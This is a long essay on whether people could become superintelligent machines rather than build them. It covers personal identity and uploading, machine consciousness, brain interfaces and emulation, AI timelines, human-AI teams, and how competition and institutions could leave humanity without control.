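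Parfit's view makes uploading much less frightening. An upload of Dave would have the same psychological links to him whatever happened to his brain, so Dave could stop worrying about whether it was "really" him. He would have to take the same attitude if he were BioDave, the biological original, dying in hospital the day after a successful scan. Parfit thought that dying while the upload lived on would be about as good as ordinary survival, but most people in BioDave's position would probably still want treatment.

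But Parfit's view also weakens the reason to insist on becoming the machine oneself. Psychological links come in degrees, and a person can have some of them with other people. Chalmers discusses how a superintelligent AI might reconstruct a dead person from brain scans, genetic material, videos, writings and the testimony of friends. With very good records, the result might be close to an upload. With poorer records, it might be a machine that had the person's sense of humour and took up their unfinished work. With poorer records still, it would be a new machine that cared about some of the same things. There is no sharp line in this range between becoming a machine and building one. If identity is not what matters, building a machine that is enough like oneself could be nearly as good as surviving.

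"Nearly" may still allow for a large difference. An heir with my values but none of my memories would have far fewer links to me than an upload would. It wouldn't remember my mother or regret my mistakes. The philosopher Mark Johnston also doubted that Parfit's conclusion follows from such cases. He argued that people's concern for their own survival didn't come from a belief in a deep fact about identity, so they needn't give it up if there is no such fact. He also thought that a strange case of division may show little about what matters in ordinary life. Parfit found his own view consoling, and wrote that once he held it, he cared less about the rest of his life and more about the lives of others. Someone who felt the same way would have less reason to become superintelligent and more reason to make sure that whatever comes next is good.

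### Merging as suicide

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks people who merge with AI may be ending their lives without knowing it. Her book *Artificial You* (2019) opens in 2045 in a shop called the "Center for Mind Design". Customers can buy upgrades such as "Human Calculator", for mathematical genius, and "Hive Mind", for experiencing the inner thoughts of loved ones (Library of Congress, 2025).

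*Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an extract from the book, describes two ways such customers could die. If microchips cannot be conscious, replacing the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness would leave a "zombie", which behaves like the customer but experiences nothing. If microchips can be conscious, too many changes might still replace the customer with somebody else.

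Schneider mainly argues against patternism, a computational version of psychological continuity that many transhumanists hold. Kurzweil expressed it by comparing himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The pattern stays even though the water constantly changes. Schneider answers with the story of Jake Sullivan, from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He lies down in the scanner looking forward to his new life, but then the doctor tells him he can get up. The android takes over his legal identity, while Jake, still dying, goes to live in a colony on the Moon.

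The man who walks out of the scanner and the android both have Jake's pattern, but Schneider argues that only one of them can be Jake, so the pattern isn't enough. She suggests that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time. The man follows such a path, but the android's would have to jump from one body to another. If patternists add this condition, they have to admit that uploading is not a way to survive. Nautilus quotes Schneider as saying that uploading "would not be a route to digital immortality but suicide."

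A follower of Parfit would say that Jake has divided, and that his disappointment shows only that one of the two resulting men is still ill. That may be correct, but the sick man has good reason to feel cheated, because he bought the scan to escape his tumour. Schneider's condition is also less of an obstacle to merging than to scanning. Chips that replace neurons inside a working brain follow the same path through space as the brain, so Dave passes her test. An implant that only adds a talent for arithmetic passes easily. Her worry about too many changes remains, but requiring a continuous path doesn't help to decide how many is too many. A review of the book in The Philosophers' Magazine also treats the lack of a principled line as a weakness of the amended theory.

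Schneider does not reject enhancement, and calls herself a transhumanist in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, an interview with the science journalist John Horgan. She advises finding out what a person is before selling people enhancements.

### Growing without changing material

A person could also become superintelligent without silicon. Suppose doctors help a woman's brain grow and rewire itself for a thousand years, until her mind is as far beyond its present state as it is now beyond a newborn's. The same animal is alive and the same brain is thinking, so she has certainly survived according to both of the views on which uploading would have killed her. Whether she has survived on the psychological continuity view is less clear, because her mind each year resembles her mind the year before, but her mind in the last year may have almost nothing in common with her mind in the first.

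David Lewis raised this problem in 1976 with the biblical Methuselah, who dies at 969 remembering hardly anything from before he was 839, because new memories have crowded out the old. Lewis suggested that we might count many overlapping persons in his life. A superintelligent woman could have room for a perfect record of her first century, but she might look back on it as we would read a stranger's diary.

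The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a very long life is worth wanting only if the person living it will still be you and its later stages make sense in terms of what you want now. The woman's brain may meet the first condition but not the second. Yet Williams also gave one of the best arguments that she should care about her later self anyway. Most people who were told they would be tortured tomorrow would be just as frightened if they were also told that their memories and character would be erased first. The woman may similarly have reason to fear pain in her distant future, even if she would recognise little of it.

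Chalmers thinks it is reasonable to believe that a person survives a complete overhaul of their mind if it happens one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at every stage. Parfit's operations are a problem for this view if surgeons perform them one after another, because each stage would closely resemble the one before, yet the patient would end up as Garbo. Bostrom's conditions for surviving as a posthuman may distinguish the two cases, since the surgeons impose Garbo's character on their patient, whereas the woman chooses her changes for reasons that come from her own life. But even if she had good reasons for every change, after a thousand years she could end up in a state that she would now dread.

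It may not matter to anyone else whether a person who has become a superintelligent machine remembers her younger self fondly, since that self will need nothing from her by then. Her commitments matter more, because any descendants who stayed human will want to know whether she still feels bound by what she promised them.

### Whether machines can be conscious

None of this helps if the upload feels nothing. Chalmers is a functionalist in the sense that he thinks consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what they are made of. He defends this view in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) with another thought experiment about gradual replacement. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.

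Suppose that a robot with silicon chips arranged exactly like your neurons would have no experience. Then in a series of cases between you and the robot, each with a few more chips than the last, consciousness has to disappear somewhere. If it disappeared all at once, replacing one neuron could end a whole field of vivid experience, and surgeons could switch it on and off by swapping the neuron and the chip. Chalmers considers this extremely implausible, because no known law of nature has such a sudden break.

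The alternative is that experience fades. Joe, who is halfway along the series, is watching a basketball game. He praises the players' bright red and yellow uniforms and complains about the noise, because his brain works just as yours would. But he sees a tepid pink and hears a distant rumble. He is conscious and rational, and nothing in his brain is malfunctioning, but he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences and can never find out. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes that Joe's experience, and the robot's, would be just like yours. He thinks this argument makes functionalism plausible but doesn't prove it.

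Ned Block objects that Joe's ability to report his own experience is malfunctioning, since it gives false results. Calling Joe healthy because his chips do what neurons would do assumes that only function matters. *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2024) reports this objection and adds another. Mogensen supposes that a conscious experience is a single pattern of activity across much of the brain, and that it has to be a pattern of brain activity. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that the thing producing it still counts as a brain. For part of the series, then, there would be no definite answer to whether Joe has your vivid experience, but he would definitely have no other, so he would never be a conscious man who mistakes pink for red.

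Many philosophers, including Chalmers, doubt that the question of whether someone is conscious could lack a definite answer. Mogensen concedes that his assumption about brain-wide patterns is the weakest part of his reply. Still, he shows that Chalmers's two options may not be the only ones.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth denies that replacing neurons with chips could even begin, because he doubts that a chip could do everything a neuron does. Some neurons appear to fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their metabolism. Nitric oxide, which carries signals in the brain, drifts freely through cell membranes, so chips would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), Seth concludes that only another neuron could seamlessly replace a neuron.

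An engineer might answer that a chip could calculate when a neuron would fire to protect itself, and fire at the same moment. Seth would say that simulating a metabolism is not the same as having one, just as nothing gets wet inside a computer that simulates rain. Chalmers agrees about the rain, but points out that a simulated computer is a computer. So the engineer's answer leads back to the original disagreement about whether simulating consciousness would produce it.

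Seth gives a positive reason for thinking it is more like rain. In his view, perception is the brain's best guess about what causes the signals it receives. Some of these guesses are about the body's condition and help to regulate it, and he thinks they underlie emotion and perhaps a basic feeling of being alive. Even single cells stay alive by constantly rebuilding themselves, which computers do not do. His view, which he calls biological naturalism, is that only living things can be conscious, though not all of them need be, and they need not be made of carbon. If he is right, uploading Dave would produce a machine that talked about his childhood and felt nothing. Gradually replacing his brain would kill him, and neither he nor anyone else would notice.

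Seth says his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether". Some of his allies disagree with parts of it. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025) welcomes biological naturalism but thinks Seth was probably wrong to rely so much on prediction. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material and describes it as very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness can be made of.

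Chalmers and Seth could both be partly right. Chalmers's principle is that a machine with the same fine-grained organisation as a conscious brain would have the same experiences. That could be true even if nobody can build such a machine out of silicon. Real uploads would probably be approximations, so a patient would need to know which differences from the original brain matter, and could not learn this from either argument.

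### What evidence can decide

Researchers can study which brain processes accompany consciousness in people who can report it, and which ones anaesthetics disrupt. They can also measure how much large-scale brain activity depends on fine biological detail, which would help show whether chips could reproduce that activity. The results could undermine particular theories, and could also show that replacing neurons is much harder or much easier than Chalmers's story suggests.

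Schneider suspects that we can eventually learn whether microchips support consciousness. An obvious experiment is to replace part of a volunteer's brain with a chip and ask the volunteer what has changed. If the volunteer reports losing an experience, the chip may have failed to copy the tissue's function. If the chip copied the function perfectly, the volunteer will report no loss whether or not there was one. Moravec's button has the same problem. Seth also notes that we lack reliable tests for consciousness outside humans and perhaps some other animals.

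Everything we know to be conscious is alive, but this is weak evidence about machines, because until recently everything that could hold a conversation was alive too. Chalmers predicts that people will lose their doubts once they have friends and relatives with partly silicon brains who behave normally. He is probably right about what people would believe, but those friends and relatives would behave the same way if Seth were right.

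### What philosophers think

The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked philosophers whether uploading, which it described as replacing the brain with a digital emulation, is survival or death. Of the roughly one thousand who answered, 54.2% accepted or leaned towards death, 27.5% chose survival and 18.4% gave some other answer. The organisers had invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly from English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey.

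Respondents were less pessimistic about a teletransporter that destroys a body and rebuilds it from new matter, with 40.1% saying the person would die and 35.2% saying the person would survive. Since the rebuilt person would have an ordinary brain, the difference may reflect doubts about digital consciousness. But only 26.8% of those asked rejected the idea that some future AI systems could be conscious, and 39.2% accepted it, so doubts about identity probably matter too. On personal identity, 43.7% favoured a psychological view, 19.1% favoured a biological one, and 14.9% thought identity is a further fact beyond body and mind.

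A 2009 survey of 931 philosophers asked about teletransportation but not uploading, and answers varied with the respondents' theory of personal identity. Among those who held a psychological view, 67% thought a person would survive teletransportation and 22% thought they would die. Among those who held a biological view, the figures were 12% and 70%.

The question about uploading didn't distinguish replacing a brain over years from scanning it in an afternoon, so the 54.2% may include people who would expect to survive Moravec's surgery. People who gave the same answer might also make different decisions, because a destructive scan risks a week of life for a man with a week to live and fifty years for a healthy woman of thirty. Chalmers points out that people who arrange to have their brains frozen at death already have to think about this, because they can leave instructions on whether a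 future doctor should revive the brain or upload what is in it.

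## Whether becoming is possible before machines overtake us

No operation can yet turn a person into a machine. If engineers build superintelligence before one can, people won't be able to choose becoming machines over building them, though they might still become machines later. Brain interfaces and brain emulation, the two technologies most likely to make this possible, have advanced quickly since 2024, but so has AI.

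### Brain interfaces in late 2026

Neuralink's robot sews fine threads carrying 1,024 electrodes into the part of the brain that controls movement. The electrodes pick up signals from nearby neurons, and software learns which signals go with which intended movements, so a paralysed person can steer a cursor by trying to move. The first patient had the operation in January 2024. Two years later 21 people had the implant, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), a fan site's summary of the company's news. On 25 November 2026 Neuralink put the number at more than 30 and said the US regulator had approved a pivotal trial, a late-stage test that can support an application to sell a device. The regulator has not approved the implant itself, as Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

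Engineers rate these devices in bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question, so picking the right square out of 1,024 conveys ten bits. By Neuralink's figures, able-bodied people using a mouse manage 8 to 10 bits a second, and one participant passed 10 in his first week. In October 2026 the company reported a record of 11.32 (Antipov, 2026, *Рекорд мозга*). By then it had trained its software on more than 50,000 hours of participants' brain activity, according to *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (Łysoń, 2026).

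Other groups have results that matter more to patients. An implant developed at the University of California, Davis, has let a man with the paralysing disease ALS speak through a computer with 99% accuracy. He used it for two years without researchers present and works full time (Constantin, 2026, *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*). *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces* (Hahn, 2026) found that most of the arrays in 14 people kept picking up intended movements, for up to 7.3 years.

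Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports the highest published data rate, over 200 bits a second, for the company's own device. Paradromics played tones to sheep and worked out from their brain activity which tones they had heard. The result shows how much the device can read, but it is less impressive than it sounds because the sheep were only listening, not choosing anything.

Several companies want to avoid putting electrodes in the brain. At its launch in January 2026, Merge Labs announced a research programme rather than a working device. It hopes to use molecules in place of electrodes, and ultrasound to carry the signals. Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million in October to read the brain with ultrasound from outside the skull, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*. Kurzweil has become an adviser to Subsense, which plans an interface using nanoparticles that people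 would take in through the nose, according to Oreskovic (2026) in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*.

Implanted electrodes reach very little of the brain. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), from another company working on ultrasound, says that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of it. The true share may be even lower, since Neuralink's implant would reach only about one neuron in eight million if each electrode picked up ten neurons. McGill's *2026 Annual Report* says Neuralink plans 25,000 channels by 2028, which would reach about one neuron in 340,000 on the same assumption.

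### Ten bits a second

Musk has said Neuralink is meant to solve a "bandwidth problem". He thinks people have far more in their heads than their fingers can type, so a faster connection to computers would let them keep up with AI. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister call this "the Musk illusion" and estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second, whatever the task.

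Their method is to ask how many different things a person could have done in a given time, leaving out differences that don't matter to the task. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or two a second. At five characters a word, that is ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, because a reader who has seen the text so far can usually guess what comes next. So the typist's rate is

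2 words × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits a second.

Finger speed does not limit the typist. In blindfold speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solve it blindfolded from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A record holder did this in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second, with almost no movement. The world's best card memoriser memorised a shuffled deck, worth about 226 bits, in 12.74 seconds, or 18 bits a second.

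Zheng and Meister's table also includes higher rates, with reading at 28 to 45 bits a second, speech at 39 and recognising objects at 30 to 50. The rates differ partly because the studies counted different amounts of the message as predictable. When Zheng and Meister assume one bit per character, as they do for typing, they put spoken English at 13 bits a second. Ten is therefore a rough figure, but the difference between 10 and 50 hardly matters here, because the light-sensitive cells of one eye can send about 1.6 billion bits a second. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10, as much as the whole person.

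If Zheng and Meister are right, a faster link will not make people much faster. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, a rate for which a telephone would be enough. Neuralink's implant collects around 200 million bits a second and can transmit about one million, according to *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026). From that million, the software extracts about 11 bits a second of what the user wants. The wireless link can already carry almost 90,000 times as much information as the user's choices require.

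*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes the estimate as contested. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks but thought that including unconscious ones, such as walking, could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). As an example of what the estimate leaves out, Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics and so has an interest in the answer, calculates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that just describing the positions of 14 groups of joints ten times a second takes about 465 bits a second.

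But people who hope to merge with AI are not trying to speed up control of their joints. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains how the two rates fit together. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides only a few times a second which face to turn next, while practised routines in the brain, spinal cord and hands control the movements. An interface can carry out the decision sooner, but the person still has to make it. Reading more of the brain doesn't remove the need to decide, because a word active in someone's language system may be one they are about to reject. The person has to confirm which decoded words they intend, which also takes time.

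Angle accepts a rate of 10 to 50 bits a second but argues that high-capacity implants are still worth having. A speed camera, for example, needs a sharp picture to read a number plate, even though the plate holds only a few characters. Someone who has lost their sight may also want to see their children's faces again rather than hear a computer describe them. These are good reasons to build better implants, but they don't make it any more likely that we could keep pace with machines.

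Jiang leaves open the possibility that the brain might contain a faster stream of plans or meanings that no body can express, since all the measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies. Researchers could test this by having people practise for years with an implant that doesn't rely on intended movements, and checking whether their rate climbs well past that of speech. Neuralink's 11.32 doesn't answer the question, because steering a cursor is itself a slow task.

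*Leverage Laws* (2026), a paper on how people work with AI agents, estimates that a person can tell an agent at most about 20 bits a second, roughly the rate of speech. According to the paper, there is much more room for improvement in what the agent can show the person, since a good diagram conveys more than a paragraph. Yet a person who understood everything at a glance would still have to think about it at human speed. To become superintelligent, people would need to change whatever makes deliberate thought slow, and Zheng and Meister say that nobody knows what that is.

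### From a fly to a person

An upload could escape this limit, since a brain running a thousand times faster on a computer would make its choices a thousand times faster too. Emulating a brain takes five steps:

1. **Preserve** the brain so that its fine structure survives.
2. **Scan** it, usually by cutting it into slices far thinner than a cell and photographing each with an electron microscope.
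3. **Trace** every neuron through the stack of images and mark where it connects to others.
4. **Model** how each neuron and connection behaves.
5. **Run** the model on a computer, with a body or a simulated one to act through.

The first and last steps, preserving a brain and running a model of it, are the furthest along. In 2018 the company Nectome and its partners won a prize for preserving a pig's brain with its connections intact. Torres mentions that Altman has signed up with Nectome to have his brain uploaded after he dies. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported simulating 86 billion very simple neurons, about as many as a person has, although more slowly than real time. They estimated the wiring from medical scans, so the simulation did not reproduce any particular person's brain.

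Researchers have so far scanned and traced whole brains only up to the size of a fruit fly's. In October 2024 an international team called FlyWire published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. The team had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons in that volume while the mouse watched films.

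| Animal | Neurons in its brain or nervous system | Compared with the fly | Wiring diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | 1/460 | Complete, 1986 |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | 1 | Complete, 2024 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 500 times | One cubic millimetre, 2025 |
| Human | about 86 billion | 620,000 times | Small fragments |

Going from a fly's brain to a human's takes a little over 19 doublings in the number of neurons. Between 1986 and 2024, the largest complete diagram doubled in size about once every four years and four months. At that pace, the first human diagram would arrive around 2107. If the size doubled every year, it would arrive around 2043. These dates are rough because the trend rests on only two data points. Mapping a human brain would also take more work than the number of neurons suggests, since human neurons are bigger than a fly's and make more connections. The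 images of the mouse sample took up about 1.6 million gigabytes, and a human brain, which is over a million times larger, would need around two trillion. People spent an estimated 33 years of working time correcting the software's tracing of the fly. Scaled up by the number of neurons, that becomes 20 million years, so a human diagram will be possible only if software does nearly all of the checking.

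Modelling may be even harder. Scientists have had the worm's wiring diagram for forty years, but nobody has built a simulated worm that does everything a real one does. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but gives much less information about how strong the connections are, how neurons respond to the chemicals drifting between them, or how they change as the animal learns. An upload that didn't model the changes from learning could not form new memories.

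In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had put an emulated fly brain in a simulated body. Its video shows the fly walking to food, cleaning itself and eating. The brain model came from earlier work by Philip Shiu and colleagues, who had every neuron in the FlyWire diagram add up its incoming signals and fire when they passed a threshold. Separate software, not derived from the fly's wiring, moved the legs. The demonstration showed that a wiring diagram with crude neurons can link some sensations to the right actions. That is a real discovery, but it falls well short of showing that a particular fly has survived the death of its body.

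*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even with neighbouring fields included. A single large AI company employs thousands. More money could therefore make a big difference to emulation, but the field has so far received very little compared with what companies spend on AI.

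### How fast the machines are coming

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, got access to internal data from Anthropic and published its results on 5 November 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the increase probably comes from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check this. The finding also covers only one company and tasks where success is easy to define. It still matters for whether people could become machines before machines overtake them, because if AI speeds up AI research more than it speeds up another field, that field falls further behind.

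Forecasts still differ by decades. On 25 November, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg. In October, the Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, expected AI with the full range of human mental abilities within two to three years. An outside panel gave much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, assuming this happens this century. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) said 2047.

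Some of this disagreement is about definitions, since the panel's milestone is considerably harder than Legg's. The panel also answered in April and May, before much of the year's progress. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), which scored 18 months of forecasts, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but perhaps not all the way to Legg's. None of these milestones is superintelligence, although AI that can do every researcher's job could presumably reach it sooner than humans would.

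Uploading would come first only if AI advanced slowly and brain mapping advanced quickly. If AI takes until 2050 to overtake everyone and the largest mapped brain doubles in size every year from now on, there could be a human wiring diagram a few years earlier, but the brain would still have to be modelled. On any faster forecast for AI, or any slower one for brain mapping, AI overtakes us first. Even Kurzweil, who is optimistic about becoming, has long predicted human-level AI for 2029 and the full merger for 2045.

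### What a joined human adds

People who merge with AI before it overtakes them might stay ahead for a while if a human and a machine together can outperform the machine alone. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested this with people who use AI through a screen.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone, and the two together on the same task. They calculated 370 effect sizes, which express differences in performance in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be averaged. On average, the combinations did much better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better of the person and the AI, by 0.23.

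The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than leaving the AI alone, by 0.54. People who know more than the machine can usually tell when to ignore it, while those who know less overrule it at the wrong moments. Combinations also did worse than the better of the two alone on decisions, such as diagnosing a disease. They seemed to do slightly better on creating things, such as writing text, although few experiments had tested this and the gain may have been chance.

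Chess shows the same thing happening over time. In 1998, a year after losing to the computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where each could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier without machines, but this match ended 3–3 because the computers cancelled out his advantage in calculation. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any mixture of people and computers, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had machines. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the computer mattered more than either a strong player or a strong machine. Chess programs kept improving, and by the late 2010s even the best players could seldom add anything to the machine's choice of move. Mixed teams had been on top for less than twenty years, although people often cite the 2005 result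 as proof that humans will always have something to add.

More recent studies fit this picture. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop product ideas, and individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it. The study didn't test AI by itself, so it can't show whether the people were helping. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), by Andrew Bean and colleagues, tested AI both alone and with people, giving 1,298 participants in Britain medical scenarios to assess. The AI models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. Users left out symptoms when they described the case and often missed the right answer when the model gave it.

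Someone who hopes to merge could argue that these failures happened because the person and the model communicated through a screen, and that sharing thoughts directly would have prevented them. That is plausible for the medical trial, where symptoms were lost in communication. It's less plausible for chess, where the machine already had the full board position and the player had nothing useful to add. A better link would bring the pair's performance closer to the machine's, but the machine would supply nearly all of it.

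Chess also has a fixed goal, while in most of life somebody has to decide what to aim for. Ten bits a second is enough for that, since it allows a choice among about a thousand options every second. But someone who only sets the goals can do it by talking, which no more makes them superintelligent than telling a taxi driver where to go makes a passenger a driver. The figures are therefore most discouraging for people who want to do the thinking themselves.

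### Building first

People usually reply that this matters little, because superintelligent machines could work out how to transform humans. If emulation needs 20 million years of checking, enough AIs could do it in one year. AI already does most of the tracing in brain maps and decodes the signals from Neuralink's implants. METR found that AI speeds up AI research, which makes it more likely that AI will speed up neuroscience too.

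It would probably speed up neuroscience less, at least at first. A new program can be tested in minutes, but an implant has to sit in a living person for years before anyone knows whether it is safe. The number of patients grows slowly for the same reason. If Neuralink's 30 or so participants doubled every year, it would take 28 years to reach everybody on Earth, and Altman's single team would have to include nearly everybody. A superintelligence might shorten the trials, perhaps by simulating bodies well enough to replace most of them, but becoming superintelligent would then depend even more on having a superintelligence first.

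So the reply allows that people could still become superintelligent machines, but only if they build such machines first and those machines are safe and willing to help. This undermines the argument that people should merge with machines to be safe from superintelligent ones, since by the time they could merge, they would already have survived those machines or failed to. For the same reason, it undermines the plan to upload a few wise people and leave superintelligence to them. People who want only a longer life or new experiences can still wait.

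Governments could stop AI at about the level of the best human scientists and use it for brain research, much as *AI 2040* proposes for alignment. People could then become superintelligent before machines do, although the AI scientists would still have to be trustworthy. Anyone who wants that outcome therefore has a strong reason to support a long slowdown. The record since the worm suggests that, without help from AI, the slowdown would have to last most of a century.

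Brain preservation could also let individuals wait for uploading technology that doesn't arrive in their lifetime. Someone who died in 2030 with a well-preserved brain could in principle be uploaded in 2130. They would have no influence over what happened in between, and would need whoever was in charge by then, human or machine, to think them worth reviving.

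## Whether humanity can choose, and what people say they want

De Garis asked whether humanity should build artilects, which assumes that humanity can decide. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They point out that humanity as a whole has no central authority and no explicit objectives. Its goals emerge from what billions of people and countless institutions do. If those people and institutions are competing, the result may be something none of them wanted.

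### Selection for efficiency

Bostrom explored this danger in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), where he considered what would happen if uploads multiplied and competed freely. In one of the two bad outcomes he described, uploads find it cheaper to buy specialised mental modules than to do all their own thinking. They replace their faculties one by one with more efficient modules, until only a network of programs remains that does complicated work but has no experiences.

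In the other scenario, minds stay conscious but stop enjoying themselves. People spend a lot of time on jokes, games, art, dancing and love. Bostrom suggested that evolution may have favoured some of these activities because they are hard to fake, and so show a person's qualities to mates and allies. Future minds might prove their abilities more easily, for example by letting others inspect their code. A mind that worked all the time would then have an advantage over one that spent time on hobbies.

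Even a small advantage in growth rate adds up. Suppose two kinds of mind start out equally numerous. One kind only works, and its population grows by 5% a year. The other devotes some resources to enjoyment and grows by 4.5%. After a thousand years there are (1.05 ÷ 1.045)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 118, workers for every mind that enjoys life. Minds running a thousand times faster than ours might reach that ratio in a year.

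Minds that enjoy life could survive even if outnumbered, keeping a small share of the world, if their property were secure. That security would depend on law and goodwill, as it would for humans living beside posthumans. Bostrom thought the only remedy might be a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. It could be a democratic world government, and could tax joyless efficiency and subsidise better lives. It would have to be in place before the minds that cared about such lives had lost most of their influence.

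### Institutions that stop needing people

People could also lose control without upgrading, and without any machine trying to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI can fill more and more of these roles, institutions have less reason to give people what they want. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes often pay little attention to their citizens, and a government that lived on the output of machines might do the same.

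The losses also reinforce one another. A company that has replaced its workers can use its profits to lobby the government, and AI that produces most of the news can make the change seem normal. Each step may make sense for whoever takes it, but humans end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", in the paper's words as quoted by Chin and colleagues.

The payments company Klarna is a partial counterexample. It introduced an AI assistant that it said did the work of 700 customer service agents and settled routine queries in under two minutes instead of eleven. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire people. Competition corrected the mistake, but only because customers still needed something the machine could not do. If a later assistant handles the unusual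 cases too, the company will no longer have that reason to keep its staff.

Going back may also get harder with time. In three randomised trials that Chin and colleagues describe, people practised with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. On fraction problems they got 57% right, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. A short experiment on fractions is weak evidence about whole professions, but a society that wanted to take a task back from machines would need people who could still do it.

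Someone who accepts this account has a reason to become superintelligent, since institutions might still need people who had upgraded. But if everyone reasons this way, they may all end up worse off.

### The upgrade dilemma

Imagine a city where everyone is content to stay human and rates that life at 10. An implant would make its users quicker at work, at the cost of some privacy and some of their old pleasures. Let *p* be the share of people who have the implant. As *p* rises, people without one lose jobs and influence, and people with one face stiffer competition from each other. Suppose that the value of each choice is:

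Staying human = 10 − 8*p*

Upgrading = 9 − 3*p*

While nobody has upgraded, staying human is worth 10 and upgrading only 9, so nobody wants to go first. Once everybody else has upgraded, staying human is worth 2 and upgrading is worth 6. The two choices are equally good when 10 − 8*p* = 9 − 3*p*, which gives *p* = 0.2. So once more than a fifth of the city has upgraded, everyone else does better by following. They all end up at 6, although they would all have preferred that nobody upgraded.

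The first fifth to upgrade might be soldiers under orders, or patients who got the implant for an illness. Even a rumour that a fifth will upgrade could be enough to make others do so, because people will upgrade if they expect a fifth of the others to.

The problem is worse if the first person to upgrade gains from it. Suppose that upgrading is worth 11 − 5*p* instead:

| Share already upgraded | Staying human | Upgrading, if going first doesn't pay | Upgrading, if going first pays |
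|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| 20% | 8.4 | 8.4 | 10 |
| 50% | 6 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| Everyone else | 2 | 6 | 6 |

In the last column, the implant is the better choice whatever the others do. People who trusted each other could avoid the first version of the problem with a promise, but the second needs enforcement. A penalty of slightly more than one point would stop anybody from going first. Once everyone had upgraded, getting anyone to go back would take a penalty of more than four points. Preventing the race therefore takes a much smaller penalty than reversing it, which fits Bostrom's warning about acting early.

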